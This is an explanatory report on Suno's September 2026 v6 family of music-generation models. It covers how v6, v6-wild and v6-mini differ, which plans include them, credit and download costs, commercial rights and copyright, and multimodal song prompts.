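# Suno's v6 music models: v6, v6-wild and v6-mini

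## What is Suno, and what did it release in September 2026?

Suno is an online service that turns a typed description of a song into a finished recording with singing, lyrics and instruments. On September 9, 2026, the company that runs it, also called Suno, replaced all of its earlier models, the trained AI systems that turn descriptions into sound, with three new ones: v6, v6-wild and v6-mini.

More than 100 million people have used Suno and more than 2 million pay for it, according to figures its co-founder and chief executive, Mikey Shulman, posted on LinkedIn in February 2026, which Music Business Worldwide reported in *Suno*. Newer counts are hard to find. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* repeated these numbers in September, and *Suno Guide*, an independent manual updated on December 2, still uses the February subscriber count.

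Four former colleagues from Kensho, a financial technology company, founded Suno in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2022. According to Tianshi's company profile *Suno*, published by Contrary Research, they first meant to build AI for searching and analysing music libraries, but an after-hours project that generated music became their focus. An early version ran as a bot on the chat service Discord in mid-2023, and the website launched that December. In June 2026 the company raised $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion.

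According to Tianshi, most users are casual and have little or no musical training. Professional musicians are the smallest group but bring in the most money per person. People want different things from the service. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, mentions in *Introducing Visuals* (2026) people who revive their high school band's songs or turn a voice memo into a song for a wedding. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios about using Suno to turn rough ideas into demos, then finishing the songs with human producers. Someone making a wedding song probably wants a complete track that sounds right, whereas Gatie wants material to work on. Suno says it built three models instead of one because of differences like this.

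### From a prompt to two songs

The easiest way to make a song is Simple mode. The user opens the Create page, selects "Simple" and writes a prompt describing the song in plain words. Suno's *Make a song in Simple Mode* gives the example "A synth pop song about having fun all night". Prompts can mix genres or specify instruments and the order of sections, and users without an idea can click on a pair of dice for a random prompt. Since September, prompts can also include recordings, images and video. Brody told Axios that Suno blocks requests for songs that imitate a known artist or an existing song.

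The user then chooses a model from a menu at the top right of the form (the free plan offers only v6-mini) and clicks "Create". This starts a generation, meaning one request to a Suno model. The example prompt gives only a genre and a subject, so the software has to supply the words, melody, tempo and singer. According to *Suno Guide*, it produces the melody, harmony, rhythm, voices, arrangement and mix together, as one recording. A producer, by contrast, might record the drums, add a bass line and then balance the two. The recording can last up to eight minutes.

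Each generation returns two different versions of the song, and running the same prompt again produces two new ones. The user can keep one version or change the prompt and try again. Suno says it learns from signals about which version a user preferred, as Music Business Worldwide reported in *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026). These records are its preference data.

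Suno charges for generations in credits. A standard generation produces two songs and costs 10 credits, a price that did not change with the new models, according to Suno's *v6 FAQ*. The free plan, also called Basic, includes 50 credits a day, which is enough for ten songs, or five generations, according to Suno's *What type of plan do I have?*. That may not be enough for someone who wants a specific result. *Suno Guide*, written by someone who made thousands of tracks on v5.5 and earlier models, reports that they typically used 50 to 100 credits to get a polished track, including first attempts and edits. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the new models.

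Many users go on working from a first result. Three terms for this come up constantly on Suno:

- An **extension** continues a song past the point where it stopped, or gives it a different ending.
- A **cover** is a new version of an existing song in another style or voice. In ordinary speech a cover is one musician's recording of another's song. On Suno the model does the performing, and the original can be the user's own earlier song or even a clip of the user humming.
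- A **stem** is one separated part of a recording, such as the vocals or the drums.

Stems are the separate parts of a song, such as the drums. In a conventional studio, these parts exist before someone mixes them, but a standard Suno generation produces the mixed song, so a user who wants the drums alone has to run a separation tool afterwards. The basic version of that tool separates a song into 12 categories of stem, according to *What's New*, Suno's running list of product changes. Only paying subscribers can use the tool, while extensions and covers are open to everyone.

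Users who want more control over the result can switch from Simple mode to Custom mode, which has separate boxes for the musical style, lyrics and title. Custom mode suits people who have already written their lyrics. With the new models, Simple mode picks the right tool, such as "Cover" or "Extend", from the user's description, so users no longer have to know the tools' names.

### The models before v6

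Suno's earliest models produced about 30 seconds of music at a time, and v3.5, released in May 2024, could produce four minutes. Suno released v4.5 to paying subscribers on May 1, 2025, with a limit of eight minutes, a wider range of genres and richer vocals. It released v5 on September 23, 2025, advertising clearer audio and more natural singing, and free users got v4.5-all on October 21. The last model before v6 was v5.5, released on March 26, 2026. Suno again promised better sound, but most of the new features were for personalisation. Subscribers could record their own voice and have it sing on their songs, or upload at least six of their own tracks to train a private version of the model.

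Tianshi counted six models on offer in May 2026. Free users had v4.5-all, and paying users could also choose v3.5, v4, v4.5, v5 or v5.5. This was presumably still the choice just before the September launch, since Suno's release notes show no other song model arriving in between. Free users were well behind, on a relative of v4.5, which subscribers had first received sixteen months before the launch. Old models remained available when new ones arrived, so a subscriber who preferred the sound of v4 could keep using it.

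### The launch of September 9, 2026

Both features disappeared on September 9, when Suno launched the new models worldwide. Brody said the company would retire the previous models the same day. Retired models can no longer make new songs, but songs already made with them remain in users' libraries. Free users moved to v6-mini, a lighter model from the same generation as the ones subscribers use. Suno developed the new models with music industry partners, including the record company Warner Music Group.

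In the announcement, *Introducing v6* (2026), Shulman wrote that Suno had built "a suite of models" for the first time, because some users want precision and control while others want to be surprised. Subscribers could already choose among half a dozen models, but these were successive versions of one product, each presented as an improvement on the last, so the choice was mostly between newer and older. The v6 models were released together and meant for different jobs. This was a little less new in the case of v6-mini, since Suno already had a separate model for free users, v4.5-all. The clearer novelty is v6-wild, a model for subscribers that Suno recommends for being less predictable than its flagship.

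Suno uses "v6" for both the whole generation and the flagship model. This report uses "v6" only for the flagship and calls the three models together "the v6 family", the phrase in Suno's release note from the same day, *Introducing v6* (2026). The table draws on the short descriptions in Suno's help page, *Current Models*, and on Shulman's announcement.

| Model | Purpose | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
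| v6 | Precise, polished results for users who know what they want | Paying subscribers |
| v6-wild | Less predictable, more varied results for users who are exploring | Paying subscribers |
| v6-mini | Faster and lighter, for turning an idea into a song quickly | Everyone, including free users |

The "mini" in v6-mini refers to the model, not the length of its songs. All three models have the same limit of eight minutes per generation, according to Suno's *What's new in v6?*.

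Suno introduced new editing features along with the models. Users can ask in ordinary language for a change to one part of a song, such as having a gospel choir sing the chorus, and leave the rest as it was. They can also combine parts of several songs in a single request. Shulman's announcement presents these as abilities of all three models, including v6-mini.

### The lineup in December 2026

v6, v6-wild and v6-mini were still Suno's current models in early December 2026. The company's release notes show no newer song model through late November, and the December 2 edition of *Suno Guide* lists these three as the only standard models that can make new songs. Subscribers can also use custom models, which are private versions trained on their own tracks. Suno automatically moved custom models built on v5.5 to v6.

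Most of what Suno has released since September is separate from the v6 family. Speech, which appeared in a test version on October 1, makes spoken pieces such as bedtime stories, together with a soundtrack. Suno describes it as a model in its own right, but it is not an alternative to the three v6 models for making songs. Visuals followed on November 17 and makes short video clips, lyric videos and album art for existing songs. A connector, in testing since late October, lets users request songs from inside AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. Suno Bridge links the service to Ableton Live, a music-production program.

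On November 4, Suno began accepting MIDI files, which store the notes of a piece rather than its sound, as the starting point for a song. At launch, this worked only with v6-wild in Simple mode, and only for subscribers.

At the September launch, Suno said two paid plans, Pro and Premier, included v6 and v6-wild. By late November it was also selling Platinum, a more expensive plan with larger allowances but the same three models as the other paid plans.

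## How do v6, v6-wild and v6-mini differ?

Suno has described the three models several times since September, and its wording has varied. Most of the differences don't matter, but a few change what a subscriber should expect, especially from v6-wild. All the descriptions are short, and none includes a measurement.

Shulman called v6 "reliable, precise" and wrote that it "consistently delivers polished music across every genre and style". Suno's *Current Models* likewise recommends v6 to people who want the most control over the result. In *What's new in v6?*, however, Suno calls it "balanced" and suggests it for everyday use, without mentioning precision. Both descriptions could be true, since a model can follow detailed instructions and still be a sensible default for short prompts. But precision matters mainly to users who specify details such as the tempo, the singer and the order of the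 sections, because thousands of different songs would satisfy a prompt like "a happy birthday song".

The differences between Suno's descriptions matter more for v6-wild. Suno calls the model "less predictable and more varied" in its announcement, but says on its help page that the results "push further from the prompt". A model could do either without the other. If someone asks ten times for a slow folk ballad with a fiddle, one model might return ten such ballads with different melodies and singers, which would be varied but faithful to the prompt. Another might return ten nearly identical techno tracks, which would be far from the prompt but not varied. A songwriter who is attached to the fiddle would want the first model. Suno doesn't indicate how varied v6-wild's results are or how far they depart from the prompt.

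Researchers can measure how closely a song matches its prompt. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026), a paper about steering a music model with predicted listener ratings, uses CLAP, software that converts text and sound into comparable lists of numbers. The more alike the two lists are, the better the music matches the words. The paper's starting model scored 0.213, and five modified versions scored between 0.242 and 0.249. Similar scores for v6 and v6-wild would show whether v6-wild moves further from the prompt, but Suno has not published any.

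The descriptions of v6-mini agree that it is fast but differ on what it is for. Shulman presents it as the model for everyone, an easy way to turn an idea into a song. The help page recommends it for making many songs quickly and for trying out ideas "before committing to a full generation". Songs made with v6-mini can be as long as those made with v6, so Suno presumably means trying out an idea on v6-mini before moving to v6. Only subscribers can do this, because free users have only v6-mini. Both models seem to use the same number of credits per song, so trying ideas on v6-mini first would save only waiting time.

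### Is anything missing from v6-mini?

All three models share the eight-minute limit, and Suno says they all interpret musical vocabulary, such as terms for instruments, structure and mood, better than its earlier models. v6-mini also appears to have every editing feature announced at the launch. In its release note from that day, Suno attributes the whole list to "the v6 family of models" and mentions only one restriction, that free users can't choose v6 or v6-wild.

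When Suno introduced MIDI input in November, it worked only with v6-wild. Custom models run on v6, according to the Suno FAQ. The FAQ also describes Max Mode, which uses more credits and is meant for longer songs, or for covers that should stay close to the original. Users can turn it on "for any generation", but the FAQ also says it makes "v6" put more into getting the song right, and doesn't specify whether "v6" includes v6-mini.

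Free users also can't separate a song into stems. This restriction comes from the free plan, not from v6-mini, the only model they have. Suno's *Start making music for free*, a page from June 2026, already listed "No stem separation" for free users, who were then using v4.5-all. CostBench's *All Suno Plans & Pricing*, an independent price list, shows the same restriction after the change to v6-mini.

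Suno implies that v6-mini does the same things less well than v6, by calling v6 its "most advanced" model and v6-mini a free version of its "premium" ones. But it doesn't say what gets worse. The singing might be less clear, the model might ignore more of a long prompt, or the difference might be too small for most people to hear. Only subscribers can use all three models, so only they can compare v6 and v6-mini on the same prompt.

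Suno has also not disclosed how large the models are or how they are built. According to Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner*, Brody declined to explain how they work, saying only that Suno had trained them on new data and put a lot of research into fine-tuning them. It is unclear whether v6-wild was trained separately. Suno describes it on its help page as "a more experimental take on v6", which could mean either a separately trained model or v6 with different settings.

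### Why would anyone want a less predictable model?

Brody answered in the same interview that musicians and producers are "often not looking for the single best output of the music model". He said they want something that widens their idea of what they could make, and called v6-wild a "brainstorming partner". This makes sense for someone who will do more work on the song anyway. A producer can take an unusual bass line out of an otherwise poor track, but that track would be no use to a parent who needs a song for a birthday party that afternoon.

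Shulman suggests finding an idea with v6-wild, then bringing it "back into v6 for further refinement". A subscriber might ask v6-wild for several versions of a chorus, keep one with a strange rhythm, and give that song to v6 as the starting point for a cleaner recording. Suno accepts its own songs as part of a prompt, so this doesn't require other software. v6 may smooth away the strange rhythm along with the rough singing, and Suno hasn't said how much of an idea v6 usually keeps.

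An example with invented numbers shows when v6-wild's extra variety is worth having, though nobody has measured Suno's models this way. Suppose a songwriter scores every song on a scale where 5 is barely usable and 8 is exciting, and each model's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Songs from v6 average 7, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.5, so about two thirds score between 6.5 and 7.5. Songs from v6-wild average 6, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so about two thirds score between 4.5 and 7.5.

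| In the invented example | v6 | v6-wild |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one song scores above 8 | 2% | 9% |
| Chance that at least one of ten songs scores above 8 | 21% | 62% |
| Chance that one song scores below 5 | Almost zero | 25% |
| Average score of the better of two songs | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Average score of the best of ten songs | 7.8 | 8.3 |

v6-wild is the worse model here on average, and yet it is far more likely to produce an exciting song. A score of 8 is two standard deviations above the average for v6 but only one and a third above the average for v6-wild, so it is much less of a freak result. Repetition then widens the gap. The chance that ten songs in a row all miss is 0.977 multiplied by itself ten times for v6, or 79%, and for v6-wild the same calculation with 0.909 gives 38%.

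The choice between v6 and v6-wild depends on how many songs a songwriter generates and how good a song they need. A songwriter who runs one generation and keeps the better of its two songs does better with v6. After two generations, the best song from each model is about equally good on average, and with more generations v6-wild does better. Each model has a 16% chance per song of reaching a score of 7.5. For someone who needs only a 6, v6 is the better choice because it reaches that score 98% of the time, compared with 50% for v6-wild.

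The example assumes that the songwriter listens to every song, which takes half an hour for ten three-minute songs, and recognises the good one. It also assumes that each song is an independent draw. If the two songs from one generation tend to resemble each other, ten songs give fewer independent chances at a good one than the table implies.

It also depends on v6-wild's average not being too low. If the average were 5 instead of 6, its chance of scoring above 8 would drop to 2%, the same as for v6, and a subscriber would get many more bad songs without getting more that score above 8. An average that low may be realistic. Roo Knows, a newsletter by someone who sells Suno prompts, reports that one Japanese reviewer found about half of their v6-wild songs unusable on launch day. If "unusable" means below 5, the average would be about 5. But this is one person's sample, reported second-hand,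 and the spread of 1.5 is still a made-up figure.

### How developers control variety

Developers can make a model's output more or less varied in several ways. The best known are adjusting the sampling temperature, adjusting the guidance strength and tuning on human preferences. Suno has not disclosed which method, if any, separates v6-wild from v6.

Temperature applies to models that build a recording piece by piece, each time calculating a probability for every possible next piece of sound and then picking one at random. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. At a temperature of 1, the software leaves these unchanged. At any other temperature, it raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 0.5 gives 91%, 7% and 2%, so the software nearly always picks the most likely piece.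 A temperature of 2 gives 52%, 28% and 20%, so it often picks less likely pieces. Some of these will be good surprises and others will be mistakes, and because each piece affects the next, one odd note can make the rest of the song strange.

Suno has previously built models that generate music piece by piece. In a podcast recorded before the v6 family came out, Shulman explained why the company chose this method, called autoregression, over diffusion, in which a model starts from random noise and gradually cleans it up into music. According to Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, Suno wanted to prioritise full songs over crisp clips. If v6 works the same way, raising the temperature would be a simple way to make a wilder version of it. But Suno says it trained the v6 family from scratch, and it may have changed the method as well.

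Guidance strength controls how closely the output follows the prompt. At each step, the software makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without it. It multiplies the difference between them by the guidance strength and adds the result to the prediction made without the prompt. If a banjo scores 2 without the prompt and 3 with it, a guidance strength of 1 gives a final score of 3, and a strength of 4 gives 6. Strong guidance produces songs that match the prompt closely and often resemble one another, while weak guidance lets the music move away from the prompt. This method best fits Suno's description of v6-wild as going further from the prompt, but the evidence is weak because the match is loose and the description is one sentence on a help page.

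Unlike the two methods so far, which can be applied to a finished model, preference tuning changes the model itself. *MusicRL* (2024) describes an early example which was, to the researchers' knowledge, the first large-scale attempt to improve an audio model with human feedback. They started with MusicLM, an existing text-to-music model, and collected users' choices between pairs of clips. They used these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a piece of music, and then adjusted MusicLM to earn higher predicted scores. In listening tests, people preferred the tuned version to the original 74% of the time. Another version, tuned on automatic measures of sound quality and fit with the prompt, won 83% of its comparisons with the original (leaving out ties). A version that combined both kinds of tuning beat every alternative more than 62% of the time.

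These large improvements help to explain why a company would tune its models this way, but they don't measure variety. A listener can say which of two clips is better, but variety is a property of a whole set of songs, so a model could win every comparison and still make much the same song each time. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025), which tunes a music model on several rewards at once, used a broader test that asked listeners about overall preference, audio quality, musicality and fit with the prompt, but not about variety.

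There is a good mathematical reason to expect tuning on listeners' votes to narrow a model's output somewhat. Suppose that 60% of listeners prefer a smooth pop version of a song, 40% prefer a rough one, and the original model makes the two equally often. The standard Bradley–Terry model converts these votes into scores, with the pop version scoring slightly higher. Training then rewards the model for high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. At a certain penalty strength, the tuned model makes the pop version 60% of the time, matching the listeners. At a quarter of that strength, the ratio of pop to rough songs rises from 1.5 to 1.5⁴, or about 5, so pop makes up about 84% of the output. At a tenth, pop makes up 98%, even though 40% of listeners prefer the rough version.

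How far this goes in practice depends on how developers use the scores and on choices that companies rarely publish. In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) released a freely available model that predicts listeners' preferences from a prompt and a clip. They trained it on votes between pairs of clips and on expert ratings, and suggest using it to filter data by keeping only the music that scores above a threshold. A high threshold would remove bad recordings, and probably also some good ones that most people dislike.

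A model can be tuned towards popular taste by degrees. The 2026 paper that measured the match between songs and prompts also built the preference score into the model as a setting, so the user or the company can request music with a high or low predicted rating. In tests on 100 clips, the correlation between the requested score and the resulting music's score was moderate, between 0.44 and 0.52, where 1 would be perfect control. Such a setting could let one model serve both people who want a safe result and people who don't. The paper also offers a little evidence against the worry that tuning narrows a model's output. All five versions came closer than the starting model to a reference collection of music, on a measure that normally gets worse if a model's output becomes very uniform. But the measure also reflects sound quality, so better quality could hide some loss of variety.

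Suno tunes its models on preferences. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG* (2026), Brody listed this among the reasons for their quality but gave no details. According to the newsletter Roo Knows, he has also said that fitting a model too closely to average taste pulls everything towards pop. The newsletter describes v6-wild as deliberately less tuned to average taste. If that is right, v6-wild still produces more of the rough results that further tuning would have made less common. This account is plausible and would explain both the surprises and the reported failures, but it is second-hand and Suno has not confirmed it. A higher temperature would also produce surprises and failures, and Suno could have combined the two methods.

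The Variety slider, a separate control in Suno's software, works in yet another way, by rewriting the user's description of the style.

### How developers make smaller, faster models

Suno calls v6-mini lighter, faster and more efficient, but has not said how it achieved this. The simplest way is to use fewer parameters, the numbers set during training that a model uses to calculate its output. A model with half as many parameters needs roughly half as much arithmetic for each piece of sound. It also has less capacity to store what it learned, which is likely to reduce quality for rare instruments or unusual combinations of styles before it affects standard pop songs.

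A small model can recover some of that loss through distillation, in which the developer runs a larger model on many examples and trains the small one to reproduce its answers. This teaches the small model more than recordings alone would. In the earlier example of three candidate sounds, a recording shows only which sound came next, while the large model also gives the probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, so the small model learns that the other two were reasonable choices. Suno describes v6-mini as a version of its premium models, which would fit equally well with distillation from v6 or with a small model trained separately on the same data.

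Developers can also speed up a diffusion model, which turns noise into music over many steps, by retraining it to use fewer. Cutting 50 steps to 5 reduces the work of the diffusion stage by 90%, but leaves less opportunity to correct errors, and the results may become less detailed or more alike. This method applies to v6-mini only if the model uses diffusion somewhere, since a purely autoregressive model has no such steps to cut.

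How long a user waits for a song also depends on their plan. According to CostBench, free users share a queue and can have four songs in progress at once, while Pro subscribers get a priority queue and can have up to ten. A free user could therefore wait longer for a song from v6-mini than a Pro subscriber waits for one from v6, even if v6-mini needs much less computing.

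## Which plan includes which model, and what does using it cost?

Every account can use v6-mini, and every paid plan adds v6 and v6-wild. Plans that cost more than Pro ($10 a month) include the same models, with larger allowances and some extra software.

Hans (2026) reported in *Suno Visuals de muziekgenerator maakt nu ook videoclips* that Suno added Platinum, its third paid plan, on November 17, together with Visuals. *Suno Guide*, which quotes Suno's help pages, reports that they now list all three paid plans. Toolradar's price comparison, *Suno Pricing 2026* (2026), found the same price and allowances for Platinum on Suno's pricing page on November 21.

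| Plan | Models | Price per month | Price per month, paid yearly | Song credits | Song downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | v6-mini | $0 | – | 50 a day | Up to 7 in total for older accounts |
| Pro | All three | $10 | $8 | 2,500 a month | 20 a month |
| Premier | All three | $30 | $24 | 10,000 a month | 60 a month |
| Platinum | All three | $120 | $100 | 15,000 a month | 120 a month |

These are standard prices before tax, and in late November Suno was offering 30% off annual plans. In June, before the v6 family existed, Suno sold Pro and Premier at the same yearly rates with the same credits. The download allowances have changed since then. Subscribers could previously save as many songs as they liked.

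Premier and Platinum also include Suno Studio, a browser-based music-production program. Platinum costs four times as much as Premier but has only one and a half times the song credits and twice the downloads, so someone who only wants music has little reason to choose it. Platinum also includes 20,000 Visual credits a month, a separate currency for making images and video, which Suno otherwise sells for $99.99. A subscriber who would buy that many every month anyway saves about $10 by choosing Platinum instead of Premier plus the pack. At Hans's figure of 300 Visual credits for a ten-second clip in standard quality, the monthly allowance covers full videos for three songs of three minutes each, with some credits left for failed attempts.

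### What credits pay for

At the standard price of 10 credits for two songs, a Pro subscriber's 2,500 monthly credits are enough for 500 songs. A free user who uses all 50 credits every day for a month can make 300 songs, 60% as many as a Pro subscriber. Free users mainly lack the two better models, most of the editing tools, and the right to earn money from their songs.

Suno charges more than 10 credits for requests that use Max Mode or include many images or videos. It has not published either surcharge or said how many images count as "many". Subscribers can only find out the extra charge by comparing their credit balance before and after a request.

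Suno does publish prices for separating a song into stems. The basic tool, Auto Split, costs 50 credits per use, according to *Suno Guide*. Ten new songs cost the same. Split from Mix takes out a single instrument or voice for 10 credits, so it is cheaper for fewer than five stems. Premier subscribers can also use Advanced Split, which costs 10 credits per stem and offers nearly 100 instruments to choose from.

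Unused monthly credits expire, even for annual subscribers, who also receive their credits monthly. A subscriber who runs out gets 50 credits a day, starting the next day, until the monthly allowance renews, according to Suno's *What happens if I use all of my paid credits?*. Only subscribers can buy additional credits, which don't expire but can be used only with an active subscription.

### The download limits

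Since September 3, Suno has limited how many songs people can download. They can still play their songs on Suno and share links to them as often as they like. The monthly download count resets on the subscriber's billing date, and unused downloads don't carry over.

According to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, a song counts as one download no matter how often the user saves it or in what format, including WAV, an uncompressed format that only paying subscribers can get. The song's stems are part of the same download, and failed attempts don't count. Each generation makes two songs, so saving both presumably uses two downloads.

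The download limits also apply to songs from before September 3, which matters most to people with large collections. Mubert's *Suno Download Limits* (2026), a guide from a competing AI music service, gives the example of a Pro subscriber with 400 songs. Downloading them all would take 20 months and cost $200 in subscription fees, with no downloads left for new songs. Mubert has an interest in putting people off Suno, but its arithmetic is correct.

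Work done in Suno Studio is exempt from the limit of 60 downloads, so Premier subscribers can download as much of it as they want. Suno says it made this exception to preserve professional ways of working. The FAQ does not explain whether subscribers can open an ordinary finished song in Studio and export it unchanged. If they can, the limit would hardly matter to Premier subscribers willing to take the extra step.

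Free accounts opened before September 3 have up to seven trial downloads, which never renew. Suno says only that newer free accounts "may occasionally receive trial downloads", according to a help page that *Suno Guide* quotes.

Anyone who reaches the limit can buy more downloads, but Suno's help pages still listed no price in mid-October, according to Mubert. So a Pro subscriber who needs 30 songs in one month can't tell whether to buy ten extra downloads or upgrade to Premier. The upgrade costs $20, so the extra downloads would be cheaper only if each cost less than $2.

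### Why Suno limits downloads

Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) says the download limits will make it "harder for bad actors to mass-export music". The concern is people who make songs in bulk, upload them to streaming services and collect royalties from fake plays. One artists' rights coalition had called Suno a "fraud-fodder factory" over this, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*.

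The limits should make this kind of fraud more expensive. Making and downloading 1,000 songs used to take two Pro subscriptions, which cost $20 a month in total. Downloading that many now takes 50 subscriptions, which cost $500 a month in total. Studio's exemption from the limits may still allow a cheaper way to do it, although exporting songs from a production program is probably slower.

Fraud only partly explains the download limits. Suno and Warner Music Group had already announced monthly limits in November 2025, when they settled Warner's copyright lawsuit and agreed on a licensing deal. That announcement was stricter about free accounts, which were to have no downloads. Udio, a competing service, switched off downloads after settling with Universal Music Group in October 2025. Universal wants AI songs to stay inside the service that made them, so that they don't circulate alongside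 its artists' recordings. Suno's limits look like a compromise between that position and the unlimited downloads its subscribers had before.

### What a song costs

The table shows the cost for a subscriber who pays monthly and uses the whole allowance on standard generations.

| | Pro | Premier | Platinum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs the credits can make each month | 500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of those songs the subscriber can download | 4% | 3% | 4% |
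| Cost per song made | 2 cents | 1.5 cents | 4 cents |
| Cost per song downloaded | 50 cents | 50 cents | $1 |

Making a song costs slightly less on Premier than on Pro, but downloads cost the same on both plans. Paying yearly lowers the cost per download to 40 cents on Pro and Premier and 83 cents on Platinum. These are minimum costs, and a Pro subscriber who downloads only two songs in a month pays $5 for each.

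One of the main objections to the plans is that users can make far more songs than they can download. According to Roo Knows, 96% of the credits on a Pro plan can never legally become a released song. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure exaggerates the loss because users are unlikely to want to release all 500 songs. Half are alternative versions from the same request, and many of the others are failed attempts.

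It is fairer to compare the download limits with the number of finished songs. *Suno Guide* reports that a finished song took 50 to 100 credits with the earlier models. At that rate, a Pro subscriber could finish 25 to 50 songs a month but download only 20, leaving 20% to 60% of them on Suno. A Premier subscriber could finish 100 to 200 and download 60. Someone who finishes fewer songs might never reach the limit. Pro subscribers who spend more than 125 credits on each finished song will run out of credits before downloads.

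Annual subscribers have a stronger complaint, since some had paid in advance for a plan with unlimited downloads. Suno addresses this in its FAQ, where it tells them they can cancel but doesn't mention a refund.

The number of unhappy users is hard to estimate. Tools.us.org's *Suno Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* counted themes in 100 App Store reviews from late October and early November. The most common complaint, about subscription costs and paywalled features, appeared in only eight reviews, while 31 called the app enjoyable or recommended it. The count used simple keyword rules and had no separate category for downloads. App Store reviewers are also probably more casual users than people who release music every month, so the limits may matter less to them.

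### Who may sell a song

Free users may use their songs only for personal, non-commercial purposes, according to Suno's *What rights do I have with the free plan?*. They can share a link to a song or play it at a party, but can't sell it or use it in an advertisement. Paying subscribers can release their songs on streaming services, sell them or use them in films and games, and Suno takes no share of the earnings, according to Suno's *What rights do I have with a paid subscription?*.

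Since September, subscribers have had to use a download on a song before they can release, sell or license it, as Music Business Worldwide points out. Suno's terms forbid recording the song as it plays instead, and Suno can close the account of anyone who does. The terms also allow Suno to mark each file with the user's plan and whether the download was permitted. A subscriber who has properly downloaded a song keeps the commercial rights to it even after cancelling, according to Mubert.

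Suno lets people remix other users' songs if those users have allowed it, but nobody may use the remixes commercially on any plan.

Suno is less clear about songs someone makes on the free plan before subscribing. Its older help page grants commercial rights to songs "made while subscribed". The August FAQ grants them for "any song that you download from the platform as a paying subscriber", which seems to include a song made earlier with v6-mini. Anyone who plans to sell a song would be safer subscribing before making it.

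### Ownership and copyright

Permission to sell a song is different from copyright, which is the right to stop other people from copying it. Brody told Music Business Worldwide that "if you're a paying subscriber, you own the music". But Suno's terms only transfer whatever rights Suno has in a song, and don't guarantee that copyright exists in it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). If there is no copyright, the subscriber gets no right they could enforce against someone who copies the song.

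The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that copyright can protect a person's own work where it is still perceptible in an AI's output, as well as a person's creative arrangement or modification of that output. According to *Suno Guide*, it excluded "the mere provision of prompts". Someone who types "a sad country song about a dog" and downloads the result can probably sell the recording but can't stop a stranger from selling it too. If they wrote the lyrics themselves, copyright can still protect the lyrics, though it may not protect the melody or the singing.

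Subscribers may not receive all the money a song earns. Suno promises to take no share, but warns in its terms that other rights holders may be entitled to collect revenue from songs distributed on outside platforms.

Platforms also set their own payment rules, whatever rights Suno grants. YouTube has banned payouts for AI-generated music, so a subscriber who pays for Pro mainly to earn money there could have full commercial rights to a song and still receive nothing for it on YouTube. In early December, Suno said it supported the ban "in spirit". *Suno users slam the music app's 'audacity' after it supports YouTube's ban* (Wilson, 2026) reports that some users threatened to leave in response.

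## How do the models make a song from audio, images or video?

In Simple mode, users can combine text, uploaded recordings, existing Suno songs, playlists, images and video in one prompt. According to Suno, the prompt can also include detailed instructions for the result. Subscribers can also start from a MIDI file, but only in a desktop browser.

Most of these inputs also work with v6-mini, so free users can try them. The phone app offers a daily song challenge on every plan. One example challenge in Suno's release notes is to turn a photo of a dog into a song about it.

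The maximum length of an uploaded recording depends on the user's plan. When Suno first accepted audio, it allowed only short clips from subscribers, as Shulman wrote in *Audio Inputs* (2024). Suno has raised the limits a lot since then.

| | Free | Paid plans |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | No uploads | 6 to 60 seconds |
| 2025 | Up to 60 seconds | Up to 8 minutes |
| June 2026 | Up to 8 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |

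The 2025 figures come from Suno's help page *How to Use*. The 2026 limits still applied in late November, according to *Suno Guide*. A 30-minute upload is far longer than any song the models can make, so a subscriber who uploads a whole band rehearsal should say which part to use. Giving a time should be enough, since one of Suno's sample prompts refers to a riff "at 0:45".

For images and video, Suno's FAQ gives no maximum number, size or length, though including many of them costs extra credits.

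MIDI is the most exact of these inputs, since a photo can't specify notes and a hummed melody may be out of tune. According to Suno's *Start Songs with MIDI* (2026), users can ask the model to play the notes as written or to develop a short phrase into something new.

### What changed in September

Suno accepted recordings, photos and video long before the v6 models. To use the 2024 audio feature, subscribers uploaded a clip, chose "Extend", set the point where the model should take over and named a genre. Suno's demonstrations included someone drumming with pens and a watering can that became psychedelic rock. The feature also accepted video clips, presumably for their sound.

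Suno added image input in October 2024 with Scenes, a phone feature first released on iPhones in the United States (Suno, 2024). Users took or chose a photo, added a description and received two 30-second songs, according to Suno's *Create Music with an Image*. Video worked in much the same way.

Each of these features took one source and some text, so someone who wanted a song from a hummed tune and a holiday photo had to upload the tune and describe the photo in words. Now one request can include both, with instructions on how to use them. Songs that start from a picture can presumably also last up to eight minutes, since Suno gives no separate limit for them.

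### A song from a photo, a recording and a journal entry

Shulman gave this example at the launch: "Make a song based on this image, this audio, and my journal entry". It shows what the models accept, but it is a poor prompt to copy because it doesn't specify what to take from each source.

Suppose the photo shows an empty kitchen at dawn, the audio is 20 seconds of humming, and the journal entry describes a last visit to a grandmother's house.

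| Input | What it could contribute | What the user should state |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | A quiet mood, a slow tempo, details for the lyrics | Whether the kitchen should appear in the lyrics or only set the mood |
| Humming | A melody, a rhythm, the sound of the voice | Whether to keep the tune, and where in the song it belongs |
| Journal entry | A subject, a sequence of events, phrases to sing | Whether to sing the entry as written or write new lyrics from it |

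A clearer prompt would ask for the hummed tune as the chorus, new lyrics based on the journal entry without any names, and piano and a low female voice to suit the photo. It should also settle any conflict between the inputs. For example, if the humming is cheerful and the photo is gloomy, the user could ask for the tune at half speed. Suno hasn't explained how the models weigh conflicting inputs.

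On an iPhone, users can share recordings from Voice Memos and text from Notes directly with Suno. The app puts a shared note into the lyrics form, which suits a finished lyric better than a journal entry meant only as background.

If a song seems to ignore one of the inputs, the user can remove the others and try again. Results vary, so it may take several attempts to tell whether that input has any effect.

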